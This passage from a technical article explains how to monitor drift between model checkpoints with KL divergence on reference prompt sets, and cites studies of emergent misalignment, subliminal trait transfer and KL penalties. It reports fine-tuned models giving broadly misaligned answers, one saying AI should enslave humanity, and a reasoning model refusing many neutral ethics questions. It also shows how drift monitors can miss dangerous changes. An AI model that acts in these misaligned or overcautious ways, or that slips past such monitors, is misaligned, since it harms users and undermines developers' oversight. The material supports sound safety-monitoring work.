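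Neutral text is the easiest source of reference prompts. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) studies models that learn to output identifiers for items in a search system. It measures their drift from the pretrained model on fixed passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The identifiers are new tokens, which would make the KL infinite in one direction, so the study drops them and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This isolates changes in ordinary language but misses any overall shift in probability toward the identifiers. If the model began to produce identifiers 30% of the time in the middle of ordinary prose, and the other tokens' relative proportions stayed the same, the measured drift would be zero.

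A model can also drift little on neutral text while losing particular skills. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of teaching a model several tasks in turn, and measured how far its internal representations moved on generic text and on each task's own inputs. In a test on Llama-3-8B, a method that stored new learning in an added lookup table caused the least movement on generic text, 6.1% compared with 30.3% for one LoRA method. But it forgot more, with average log loss on earlier tasks rising by 0.69 compared with 0.46. Drift on each task's own inputs did track forgetting. The study measured internal representations, so the result may not carry over exactly to output KL, but it is a good reason to include prompts for any skill the developer wants to keep.

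If a developer trains a model to code better, a high KL is expected on coding prompts but surprising on medical questions. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) studies how to make models forget specified facts. It measures KL(vetted‖current) only on a fixed set of contexts unrelated to those facts, so the result describes side effects. A drift monitor can also isolate side effects by putting the prompts that an update targets in a separate group.

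The contexts in that study include the beginning of a response as well as the input. This is useful for tool-using agents, because a developer can store a long transcript up to the moment before a command and compute the token-level KL there, a point that short questions would never reach. Long contexts take more compute, however, since 100 transcripts of 20,000 tokens contain ten times as much text as 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens. A product with users in several languages needs prompts in each of them, because further training may be mostly in English, and the model may keep refusing a request in one language but not in another. Translating the same high-stakes prompts lets the developer see in which language the model has drifted most. The comparison should use changes since the last update instead of raw totals, because a tokenizer that splits Thai into more pieces than English will give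 longer Thai responses and therefore larger sums. The number of prompts also grows quickly, since ten kinds of request in five languages, with 30 prompts for each combination, already make 1,500.

### How many random prompts cover a rare kind

If a kind of request makes up a fraction f of traffic, the probability that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For this to be 5%, n must be about 3/f, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That means about 300 prompts for a kind that makes up 1% of traffic, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%.

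If one in a thousand prompts is of a certain kind, a random set of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Such a set contains three examples on average, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 15,700 prompts.

Reviewers can also miss a change on a prompt that is in the reference set. Suppose the set has 3,000 prompts, one of them asks for help with a weapon, and the sequence-level KL on that prompt rises by 10 nats. A typical response from the current checkpoint is about 22,000 times as probable under that checkpoint as under the vetted one. The average over the set rises by 10/3,000, or about 0.003 nats. If reviewers have been accepting updates with an average KL of up to 0.02 nats, they could accept this one without noticing the change.

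By the same arithmetic, if a developer tests 300 randomly chosen prompts of one kind and none has moved, the share of such prompts that would have moved is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to random samples. Three hundred prompts that a reviewer wrote in an afternoon are probably too similar to support it.

### Strata and weights

Stratified sampling solves most of the coverage problem. The developer divides requests into kinds, called strata, and takes a set number of prompts from each, however rare the kind is in traffic. If a kind makes up one in a thousand requests, a random sample of 900 prompts would contain about one example of it, while a stratified sample of the same size with three strata can contain 300.

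Stratifying also removes chance variation in the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, two checkpoints differed by 0.02 nats on arithmetic questions and 0.20 on requests for advice. If traffic splits evenly between them, an unstratified random set of 400 prompts will contain 200 requests for advice, give or take about 10, a variation that alone shifts the average by about 0.0045 nats.

To turn strata back into one number, the developer has to choose weights:

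weighted average = Σ (weight of stratum) · (mean KL in stratum)

The weights add up to 1 and determine what the average measures. Suppose an assistant's traffic is 60% coding, 39.9% writing and advice, and 0.1% dangerous requests. The mean KL is 0.02 nats on coding and 0.05 nats on writing and advice. On dangerous requests, it rises from 0.02 to 3.0 nats after an update.

| Weights (coding, advice, dangerous) | Average before | Average after |
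|---|---|---|
| Traffic shares: 60%, 39.9%, 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Equal: one-third each | 0.030 | 1.02 |
| Developer's choice: 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.032 | 0.63 |

Weighting by traffic share makes the average the expected divergence on a user's next request. This average is the right measure of how different the product will feel, but a poor measure of safety, because the change that matters most adds only 0.003 to it. Equal weights give the expected divergence on a kind of request picked at random, so the result depends on how finely the developer divided requests into kinds. Weights based on stakes express a judgement about which changes matter, and are reasonable as long as the developer writes them down before seeing any results.

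If every stratum has the same number of prompts, a plain average over the set weights all strata equally. To recover the traffic average, each prompt needs a weight equal to its kind's share of traffic divided by that kind's share of the set. With 300 prompts per stratum, a coding prompt gets a weight of 1.8 and a dangerous request gets 0.003. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink benchmarks, describes the same correction, called inverse-probability weighting, for methods that deliberately favour informative questions.

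Theoretical guarantees depend on the prompt weights too. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average KL from a base model limits how far the average score on a task can move, but only if both averages use the same prompt distribution. A low traffic-weighted KL therefore guarantees little about dangerous requests as a group. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* includes the prompt distribution in its definition of drift. A drift report should also specify that distribution, because two developers with the same checkpoints and different prompt weights could publish averages of 0.035 and 1.02.

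### KL by prompt family in reasoning models

In a June 2026 study of reasoning models, Kini and colleagues measured KL separately for different kinds of prompt. They compared three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with a common baseline, the instruction-following model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The three represent different training methods: reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR), supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning (s1.1), and imitation of a stronger model (a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model). For scale, they also measured the KL between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its base model.

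They used three families of prompts. The out-of-distribution prompts are news questions. In the wider study, some of these are about events after the models' training data ended, so a model should admit that it doesn't know the answer. The ethics prompts ask for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" on a described action. They are either neutral or include a jailbreak that instructs the model to disregard human values. The toxicity prompts are offensive sentence openings for the model to continue, with a system prompt that is neutral, encourages offensive language or forbids it.

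Kini and colleagues computed the plain average log ratio of responses from the later model in each pair. If the instruction-following model is the vetted checkpoint, this average estimates the sequence-level KL(current‖vetted).

| Prompts | Base → instruct | Instruct → DeepScaleR | Instruct → distilled | Instruct → s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.35 | 8.47 | 12.27 | 294.32 |
| Ethics, neutral | 8.59 | 19.28 | 26.59 | 409.57 |
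| Ethics, jailbreak | 9.50 | 22.57 | 31.81 | 430.43 |
| Toxicity, neutral | 23.38 | 345.65 | 357.40 | 474.24 |
| Toxicity, encouraged | 18.93 | 345.14 | 352.31 | 473.65 |
| Toxicity, forbidden | 16.86 | 324.93 | 330.12 | 465.22 |

The choice of prompt family changes the conclusion. On news questions, DeepScaleR and the distilled model are both closer to the instruction-following model than that model is to its own base. On neutral toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's divergence is about 15 times the base-to-instruct divergence. A developer who tested only news questions might have approved a model that had moved 40 times as far on another family. By comparison, the system prompt made little difference within the toxicity family.

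Much of the gap between families may come from length, though. The toxicity prompts ask for a continuation of about 150 words, while the ethics prompts ask for one or two words and the news questions for an exact answer. The drift analysis doesn't report response lengths, so the totals can't be converted to a mean per token. It also gives no sample counts or error bars. The base-to-instruct figures come from the same prompts and vary by less than a factor of three, which suggests that the length of the requested answer isn't the whole explanation. Long reasoning traces could account for some of the rest.

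The same study's behaviour audit shows why the families need separate thresholds. DeepScaleR refused 46% of short ethics questions with a neutral prompt, while the instruction-following model never refused, yet DeepScaleR's KL on the neutral ethics prompts was only 19 nats. On neutral toxicity prompts, its KL was 346 nats, and its average toxicity score rose from 12 to 24 out of 100. Both changes are serious, but a single threshold of 50 nats, for example, would have flagged only the toxicity change.

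Kini and colleagues report that the models with the largest KL tended to show the sharpest declines in trustworthiness. This tendency depends heavily on s1.1, which has the highest KL in every row. They audited models of up to 14 billion parameters but calculated KL only for the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, and they describe the analysis as diagnostic, not causal. The analysis is better evidence for measuring drift by family than for any particular figure.

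### Summaries other than the mean

Means for each stratum are the most useful addition to an overall average because they show which kinds of request changed. They still dilute a change that affects only some of a stratum's prompts. For example, an overall mean of 0.05 nats over 3,000 prompts can come from a divergence of 0.05 nats on every prompt, or from 10 nats on 15 prompts in one stratum of 100 and zero on the rest.

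| Summary | Every prompt moves by 0.05 | 15 prompts move by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.05 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.05 | 10 |
| Largest value | 0.05 | 10 |
| Mean of the affected stratum | 0.05 | 1.5 |

An upper quantile reveals a concentrated change only if the share of prompts affected is larger than the share above the quantile. Here 0.5% of prompts moved, so the change shows up in the 99.9th percentile but not the 99th. The maximum can reveal a change in a single prompt, but noise inflates it more than the other summaries. Running the vetted checkpoint against itself gives a noise floor for each summary. If the 99.9th percentile is usually 0.4 nats when nothing has changed, a reading of 0.5 is unremarkable.

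It is also better to rank individual prompts by how far each one's KL exceeds its own floor than by raw KL. A request for a poem has many plausible openings and a high floor, while a sum has a low one, so ranking by raw KL tends to put poem requests first.

Someone eventually has to read the responses, and the positions with the highest KL are not always the most informative. Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had one version answer the WildChat prompts, then scored each token position by dividing its KL, estimated from the top 20 tokens, by the sum of the two models' entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this score favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, they sampled 20 short continuations from each version.

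Most of the differences were in formatting. For example, one version opened equations with two dollar signs and the other with one, or one used headings and the other bold text. The two automated methods also found mainly formatting and tone differences between these versions, and a direct count showed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The versions may therefore differ mainly in style, in which case the KL ranking was accurate. Reading only the top of a ranked list is still risky, because a new style can fill the first hundred places and push other changes further down.

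Comparing pairs of full responses can reveal rarer changes. One of the two methods uses a language model to list the differences between each pair, groups similar differences, and summarizes each group in a sentence. Kempf and colleagues tried it on a Qwen model that had been trained on risky financial advice and had begun to give harmful advice more broadly. The method detected the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of cases on held-out WildChat prompts, and also a drop in average response length from 496 tokens to 68. In a KL ranking, the change in length would probably have been far more conspicuous than the harm. A reviewer with time to read 50 pairs might take the pairs that changed most from every stratum and add a few random ones, so that one widespread change of style doesn't dominate the sample.

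A developer can also search for new prompts instead of ranking the ones in a set. *DriftScope* (2026) does this for image generators. It adjusts a prompt until the internal attention patterns of two checkpoints differ as much as possible, then produces a ranked list of the words that fine-tuning affected most. A similar search on language models could find changes that no prompt in the reference set reveals. But it would find different prompts for every update, so its results could not show a trend over time.

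### What published studies used

Most published comparisons have used prompt sets too small or too uniform to find a rare change. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), which studied how much models forget during further training, estimated KL(vetted‖current) from 100 evaluation examples. The table lists this and other studies, and its last column shows how common a kind of request would have to be for a random sample of each study's size to have a 95% chance of including it.

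| Study | Prompts | Number | Smallest share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | The letter "x" | 1 | 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | Prompts for comparing endpoints | 25 | 11% |
| Chen and colleagues | Evaluation examples | 100 | 3% |
| Amini and colleagues | Openings of film reviews | 512 | 0.6% |
| Kempf and colleagues | Real user requests | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The column makes most of these studies' prompt sets look better suited to monitoring than they are, because only the WildChat prompts come from general traffic. Even a very large set of film reviews would not reveal a change in how a model handles medical questions. This isn't a flaw in the studies, since none was designed to monitor a deployed assistant, but a developer shouldn't copy their set sizes.

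Paula and colleagues come closest to the full method. They use a fixed reference set, separate from both training and test data, but don't report its size or contents. Their largest KL divergence, about 8 nats for a Gemma model after three rounds of training, is hard to interpret because readers can't tell what kind of request the model had drifted on.

### Choosing a small subset

A developer with a large pool of prompts may want a smaller set that represents it, especially if the prompts are long transcripts. Most of the relevant research is about benchmarks and aims to predict a model's full score from a few questions. Random choice is the simplest method, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that small random subsets can have high variance. *Learning More from Less* (2026) tested subsets of 10 to 50 questions from five benchmarks and judged them by how well they predicted other models'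 accuracy and ranking on the full set.

Some methods choose prompts based on how earlier models answered them. This is risky for drift monitoring, because the prompts that separated earlier models may not be the ones on which the next update goes wrong. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) avoids this risk by using only the text of the prompts. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and picks a subset by a rule called facility location. The rule looks for the subset that maximizes the total similarity between each prompt in the pool and its nearest chosen prompt. On 35 benchmarks, 18 models and more than 61,000 prompts, this method preserved the models' scores better than 12 others.

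A subset that predicts average accuracy well could still be a poor safety monitor. Facility location sums similarity over all prompts, so a cluster of 3 unusual prompts in a pool of 3,000 can add at most 3 points to the total, while a prompt at the centre of a large cluster can add hundreds. With a small budget, facility location will leave out the unusual prompts. It is safer to apply it within each stratum, after deciding how many prompts the stratum gets. The developer can then weight each chosen prompt by the number of pool prompts it represents, so that the stratum's mean approximates the mean over the whole pool.

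## Reference sets that go stale or enter the training data

A reference set matches the product when the developer builds it. The product then changes while the prompts stay the same, so the same KL value can come to mean something different. The prompts can also leak into the training data, which changes how the model answers them but not necessarily how it answers anything else. Some developers deliberately train on such prompts, using the KL as a penalty, so the measured KL partly reflects that penalty.

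### How a reference set goes stale

A reference set goes stale when users start making kinds of requests it doesn't cover. Suppose a set covered nearly all requests when reviewers approved the model, but a year later 30% of requests involve a spreadsheet feature that the set does not contain. The KL divergence between the approved and current checkpoints is 0.02 nats on the old kinds of requests and 0.30 on spreadsheet requests, where most of the further training took place. The divergence measured on the reference set is still 0.02, but the average over real requests is 0.104, about five times as high.

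A developer can tell that a reference set has gone stale without measuring divergence, by assigning a few hundred recent requests to the existing strata each month and counting those that fit none. If the count keeps rising, the set needs new strata. The count does not reveal changes within a stratum, such as users pasting whole contracts where they used to ask one-line legal questions, so it helps to compare prompt lengths too.

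New tools make the two directions of KL differ. Suppose an update teaches the model to use a web search tool. The hidden instructions describe the tool to both checkpoints, but the vetted checkpoint starts its response with a search 0.1% of the time and the current one does so 60% of the time. At that token, KL(current‖vetted) is 3.5 nats and KL(vetted‖current) is 0.9. Nearly all the stored continuations answer without searching, so they show that the model has changed at the first token but almost nothing about how it uses search results. Because the high reading is expected, reviewers who see it every month will learn to ignore that group of prompts. It is better to give tool use its own stratum and review.

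If the product's hidden instructions change, the developer can keep testing with the old ones, which users no longer receive, or switch to the new ones, which reviewers didn't use when they vetted the checkpoint. As with a new chat template, the developer can run the vetted checkpoint under both sets of instructions to see how much of the divergence comes from the instructions.

Some prompts go stale because the world changes. On a question about who a country's prime minister is, the vetted checkpoint will still give the old name after a new one takes office, so the KL rises once the current checkpoint has learned the new name. A few such prompts are useful for checking that the model's knowledge is current, but they should be left out of the average used to decide whether to repeat a safety review.

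### Rotating the prompts

Replacing some of the prompts regularly, for example a quarter of them every three months, keeps the set in line with changing usage, but the replacement can look like drift. Suppose the old set gives 0.050 nats in the first quarter and 0.060 in the second, and the new set gives 0.090 in the second quarter and 0.095 in the third. A chart that switches sets between the second and third quarters shows a jump from 0.060 to 0.095. Of that 0.035-nat jump, 0.030 is the difference between the two sets on the same pair of checkpoints, and only 0.005 is the model's drift on the new set since the second quarter.

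The developer can only separate the two effects by running both sets on at least one common pair of checkpoints, so the sets should overlap for one or two updates. Plotting two separate lines with a visible overlap is better than joining them by multiplying the new readings by 0.060/0.090. That scaling assumes that the model drifts in the same proportion on both sets, and the developer rotated the prompts because that assumption was doubtful.

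If the developer has kept every past checkpoint, the overlap can cover the model's whole history. The vetted checkpoint can generate continuations for prompts written after it passed review, and each saved checkpoint can score those same continuations, so the chart for the new prompts goes back to the first update. This is a good reason to keep old weights, along with software that can still run them, since storing weights costs little compared with training.

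The rule for retiring prompts matters as much as the overlap. Suppose 380 prompts have moved by 0.01 nats and 20 have moved by 2 nats, so the mean is about 0.11 nats. A developer who retires the 20 as "unstable" and replaces them with typical prompts lowers the mean to 0.01 and hides the only real change in the set. It is safer to retire prompts at random within each stratum, or by age, and to choose the rule before seeing the latest readings.

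The developer should probably keep a small group of prompts, mainly high-stakes ones, in the reference set permanently, because only these give an unbroken record of drift. But the longer the developer uses them, the more likely they are to leak into the training data.

### Replacing the vetted checkpoint

When a new checkpoint passes a full review, it can replace the previous vetted checkpoint. The measured divergence then immediately drops to the noise floor, although the model has not moved back toward its earlier behaviour. A chart of the divergence needs a clear break at that point.

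Resetting the baseline can also hide a gradual slide. Suppose the share of responses that comply with a kind of request the model should decline goes from 0.1% to 0.5%, 2% and then 5% over three releases, and the developer resets the baseline each time. If nothing else about the model changes, the readings are:

| Comparison | Share of responses | KL(current‖vetted) |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.004 nats |
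| Second release | 0.5% to 2% | 0.013 nats |
| Third release | 2% to 5% | 0.016 nats |
| Third release against the original | 0.1% to 5% | 0.148 nats |

An alarm set at 0.02 nats never goes off, even though the last release is more than 0.14 nats from the original. The three readings add up to only 0.033 nats.

The developer should therefore keep the first vetted checkpoint and report the divergence from both that checkpoint and the latest vetted one. Only the divergence from the latest needs to trigger a new review, since reviewers approved every step in between. The divergence from the first measures how much change they have approved in total. They may be content with that total, but they should know it, especially if different people carried out each review. The comparison with the first checkpoint has to end when the tokenizer changes, and the report should then state the last figure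 before the change instead of starting again from zero.

### What leaked prompts do to the reading

Reference prompts can enter the training data by accident. Staff may paste them into a shared document that a data team later collects, or an outside reviewer may send them through an interface that logs requests. Cursor retrains Composer on user interactions about every five hours, so any reference prompts a reviewer typed into the ordinary product would become training data unless someone filtered them out.

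Public benchmarks have the same problem. Once the questions and answers are online, a later model may train on them, and its score then measures memory as well as ability. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses a Faroese question-answering test, chosen partly because it was new and hand-written, so the models had probably never seen it. Kaczér and colleagues also used GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and argued that contamination was no concern because reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy. That argument is weaker, because a model could have memorized some answers and still had room to improve.

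A contaminated benchmark nearly always gives too high a score. With KL, the direction of the error depends on what leaked.

Leaked prompts without responses usually have little effect, because chat training normally teaches the model to predict only the assistant's words. Training on leaked responses from the vetted checkpoint pulls the current checkpoint back toward it. The usual training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives a training text. If those texts were sampled from the vetted checkpoint, the loss equals that checkpoint's entropy, which training cannot change, plus KL(vetted‖current). Training on many leaked responses therefore reduces the KL on the reference prompts, while the model may keep drifting elsewhere.

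With only one or two leaked responses per prompt, the model may instead memorize them, and the effect on the measured KL depends on the estimator. Suppose that in the three-token example, where the vetted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the one stored continuation is B. After training on it, the current checkpoint gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03. The log ratio of vetted to current on the stored token is ln(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, so the plain average falls and may go below zero. An estimator that uses the full distributions would report the true KL(vetted‖current), which is +1.08 nats. Stored continuations that haven't leaked will almost never give a large negative average if the sample is reasonably large, so such an average is good evidence of a leak.

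Training on reference prompts with answers from people or another model pulls the current checkpoint away from the vetted one, so the KL rises. If a data team finds poor answers to some reference prompts and writes better ones for training, the monitor will report drift on those prompts.

The current checkpoint's own responses to the reference prompts can also enter the training data through product logs. Training on an unselected sample of a model's outputs has no effect on average at first, because the sample comes from the distribution the model already has. But most training on logs selects responses that users or raters liked, which pushes the model further toward whatever they favour.

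| Leaked text | KL on the leaked prompts | KL on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | Little change | Little change |
| Many responses from the vetted checkpoint | Falls | Falls less, if at all |
| One or two stored continuations, memorized | Plain average falls, full-distribution estimate rises | Little change |
| Answers from people or another model | Rises | Rises if the answers teach a general habit |
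| The current checkpoint's own responses, unselected | Little change | Little change |
| The current checkpoint's own responses, selected by ratings | Usually rises | Rises if the ratings favour a general habit |

These expectations come from the training loss, and a particular model may behave differently. The effect of leaked text about safety testing is harder to predict. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 4 as noting that training on AI safety data degraded the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. If leaked test transcripts had that effect, the rise in KL would be real drift.

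Compression can distort the measured KL in a similar way even if the reference prompts haven't leaked. Some methods choose how to round a model's weights by keeping its errors low on a small sample of text, called calibration data. If the reference prompts resemble this data, the KL will probably understate how much compression has changed the model's outputs on other text.

### Testing for leakage

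The most reliable test is a private twin set. The developer selects twice as many prompts as the reference set needs, splits each stratum at random, and keeps one half private. Only a few people can access the private half, and they run it on machines that keep no logs. At first, both halves should show the same KL apart from noise. If the working half's KL later becomes clearly higher or lower than the twin's, something has affected those particular prompts.

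The test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real gap from noise. If the KL has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across prompts, the difference between two halves of 400 prompts each has a standard error of about 0.007, so only gaps above roughly 0.014 stand out. Pairing each prompt in the working half with a twin of similar subject, length and format can reduce this error. If the KLs within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.003. Each use of the twin set gives it another chance to leak, so it is best run only before major releases.

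Paraphrasing the prompts takes less work. The developer rewords each prompt and compares the KL on the two versions. Memorized answers often depend on the exact wording, so leakage tends to make the two values differ. They will differ a little anyway, so the useful signal is a change in the gap since the vetted checkpoint passed review. A stable gap doesn't rule out leakage, because a model trained heavily on a question may give the same answer to a reworded version.

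A marker string can show that a file has leaked. The developer puts a random string, such as 32 hexadecimal digits, at the top of every file that contains the reference set, but not in the prompts themselves. Anyone preparing training data can search for the string and remove the file. If they miss the file, the developer may still be able to detect the leak by testing the model. A model that has never seen the string should give it a probability of around 16⁻³², or a log probability near −89. The developer compares the current checkpoint's log probability for the marker with its log probabilities for 99 new random strings of the same length. If the file did not leak, the marker has only a 1% chance of scoring highest of the 100. A marker doesn't help if someone copied the prompts without it, and a model may not memorize a string that it saw only once.

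Regular rotation provides another test with no extra work. If the new prompts come from the same strata by the same procedure as the old ones, the two groups should have similar KL. Much lower KL on the old prompts suggests that leaked responses or repeated tuning have pulled the model toward its old answers on those prompts. The comparison only works within strata that existed before the rotation, since prompts for a new feature would differ anyway.

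### Emergent misalignment and the KL penalty

A developer can also use the prompts in training on purpose, by adding the KL from the vetted checkpoint to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ · KL

The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the model. The recent experiments are mostly meant to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those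 questions. In their earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found that presenting the insecure code as material for a security class prevented the effect.

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a penalty could stop this. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets: insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The penalty compared the model with its original version on the training examples themselves. Afterwards, a language model judged the answers to eight general questions, each in three formats, and to held-out questions from the dataset's own subject. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, the results were:

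| Penalty weight λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by about 92% on average across the four datasets. It also cut misaligned answers within the trained subject by almost half. Kaczér and colleagues count this second reduction as a drawback, because a provider's customer may have a harmless reason for wanting a narrow change, and a penalty that blocks that change is blocking learning in general. Results were similar for the larger model.

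These figures are imprecise. Each comes from a single training run, and two reported results for the same model, legal dataset and λ = 0.1 are 2.21% and 2.96%. Eight questions is also a small sample, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as uneven from one question to another. But the fall from around 20% to 2% is too large for either problem to explain.

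*Selective Generalization* is closer to penalizing a reference set, because it computed the KL on separate alignment data rather than on the task's own examples. This simple penalty did better than more sophisticated ones in a comparison of seven methods, and adding the alignment data to the training mix was not enough to prevent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues reached a different conclusion about mixing. Their best method added 5% of ordinary examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. General misalignment then stayed below 1.5% on all four datasets in the 7-billion-parameter model and ranged from 0.3% to 7.9% in the larger one. Both models still learned the narrow task nearly as well as they did without the added examples. Careful selection may explain the difference, although adding random examples also worked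 fairly well in their tests. Mixing in good examples has an advantage for drift monitoring because the training loss doesn't include KL, so training is less likely to make later KL readings misleading by accident.

### What the penalty costs

The penalty restrains every change in the output distribution, including the ones the developer wants. To show this, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of algebra problems in which the symbols change meaning. A plus sign might stand for multiplication, for example. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 30% and 38% on the three altered versions. With the penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On the version with normal symbols, the penalized model learned as well as the others.

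OpSwap is an extreme case because the original model gives the right answers almost no probability. On the Faroese questions, which resemble a real customer's task, the penalized model scored 44.6% and the unpenalized one 41.6%. In reinforcement learning on school maths, final accuracy fell as the penalty weight increased. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters started at 66% correct and reached 91% without a penalty, 88% with a weight of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3. With a weight of 1.0 it ended at 61%, below where it started.

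In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on ordinary maths and coding data, with no harmful data, both with and without a penalty on KL(current‖vetted). They then compared each model's scores with its original scores on tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias, power-seeking and other behaviours. The average absolute change was 4.68 percentage points without the penalty, 4.26 at a penalty weight of 0.05, 3.80 at 0.10 and 2.29 at 0.50.

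In the wider study of four models, fine-tuning without the penalty improved 28 of 60 alignment scores and worsened 30. The penalty pulled both the improved and the worsened scores back toward the original, so it would work against a developer trying to repair a fault in the vetted checkpoint.

### What happens after the penalty ends

Developers can't train under a heavy penalty indefinitely if it blocks useful learning, so it matters whether the model keeps its behaviour once the penalty ends. The evidence conflicts. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that a small amount of training without it brought the broad misbehaviour back. The proposed explanation is that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment on one subject and requires a smaller change in the weights. If so, the penalty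 keeps the model from reaching the easiest solution, and training without the penalty lets the model reach it.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a temporary penalty could be enough to mitigate subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it write number sequences or maths solutions, and removed any text that mentioned the animal. A student model trained on the rest often became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

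The method penalizes KL(vetted‖current) at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then steadily reduces the penalty to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty cut the average rise in the chance of naming the animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 for number sequences, and from 3.3 to 0.9 for maths solutions. Accuracy on maths problems rose by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty, but one Llama model gained seven points less with it. The rise in animal naming for maths solutions varied so much between models that its average is uncertain.

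In a second experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues separated the task from a style. They had the teacher solve maths problems in French and trained a small student on its solutions. They then asked the student 100 simple questions in English and measured how often it answered in French, averaged over all of training.

| Penalty during training | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
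| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then declining to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The untrained student scored 29.3% in maths and 5.5% on the French measure, partly because the language detector makes mistakes. In the third row, the model trained on French text for about 128 steps with no penalty and still answered mostly in English. A student that was never penalized was answering in French more than 90% of the time within 100 steps. The averages include the penalized first pass, but even if that pass stayed at 5.5%, the other two passes must have averaged only about 8%.

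A short early penalty had a lasting effect on a language habit, but in Soligo and colleagues' work, misalignment returned after the penalty ended. Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why their method works. They also could not reliably transmit misalignment through unrelated data, so they have no result for the kind of trait a safety reviewer cares about most. Findings about how fast misalignment comes and goes may also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. With lengths matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

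A developer can test this on a copy of the model. After penalized training, the developer trains the copy for a few hundred more steps on ordinary task data without the penalty, and measures the KL on the reference set before and after those steps. If the divergence jumps, the low reading depended on the penalty, and the next routine update may raise the divergence too.

### Reading the KL of a penalized model

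Computing a training penalty on the reference set makes the monitor partly circular. Training then lowers the number that the developer will later read as evidence of stability, and it can do so on 3,000 prompts without keeping the model's outputs stable on others. How far the penalty's effect spreads has to be tested. The results are somewhat encouraging, since penalties computed on bad medical advice and on French maths solutions did reduce unwanted behaviour on unrelated questions.

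Developers who use a KL penalty should compute it on one set of prompts and monitor drift on another set from the same pool. If KL is 0.005 nats on the penalized prompts and 0.03 on the monitoring prompts, the penalty is limiting drift mostly on the prompts it was applied to. Measuring on the private twin set is better still, because nobody has used its results to tune λ.

Past readings also no longer help set the alarm threshold. If reviewers accepted 20 updates that were trained without a penalty and measured up to 0.02 nats, they learned how unpenalized models behave at that distance. A penalized model at the same distance has diverged where doing so reduced the task loss most, possibly on a few prompts, and the reviewers have no experience with such models. The developer would have to read responses from several penalized updates before relying on any threshold for them.

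## What a given divergence allows a behaviour's rate to do

A reviewer deciding whether to accept an update mostly wants to know how often the model now does certain things, such as writing malware on request or inventing a source. A KL reading bounds how far that rate can have moved since the review, but doesn't give the rate itself. The bound comes from splitting sequence-level KL into three parts, one of which depends only on the rate.

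### The three-part split

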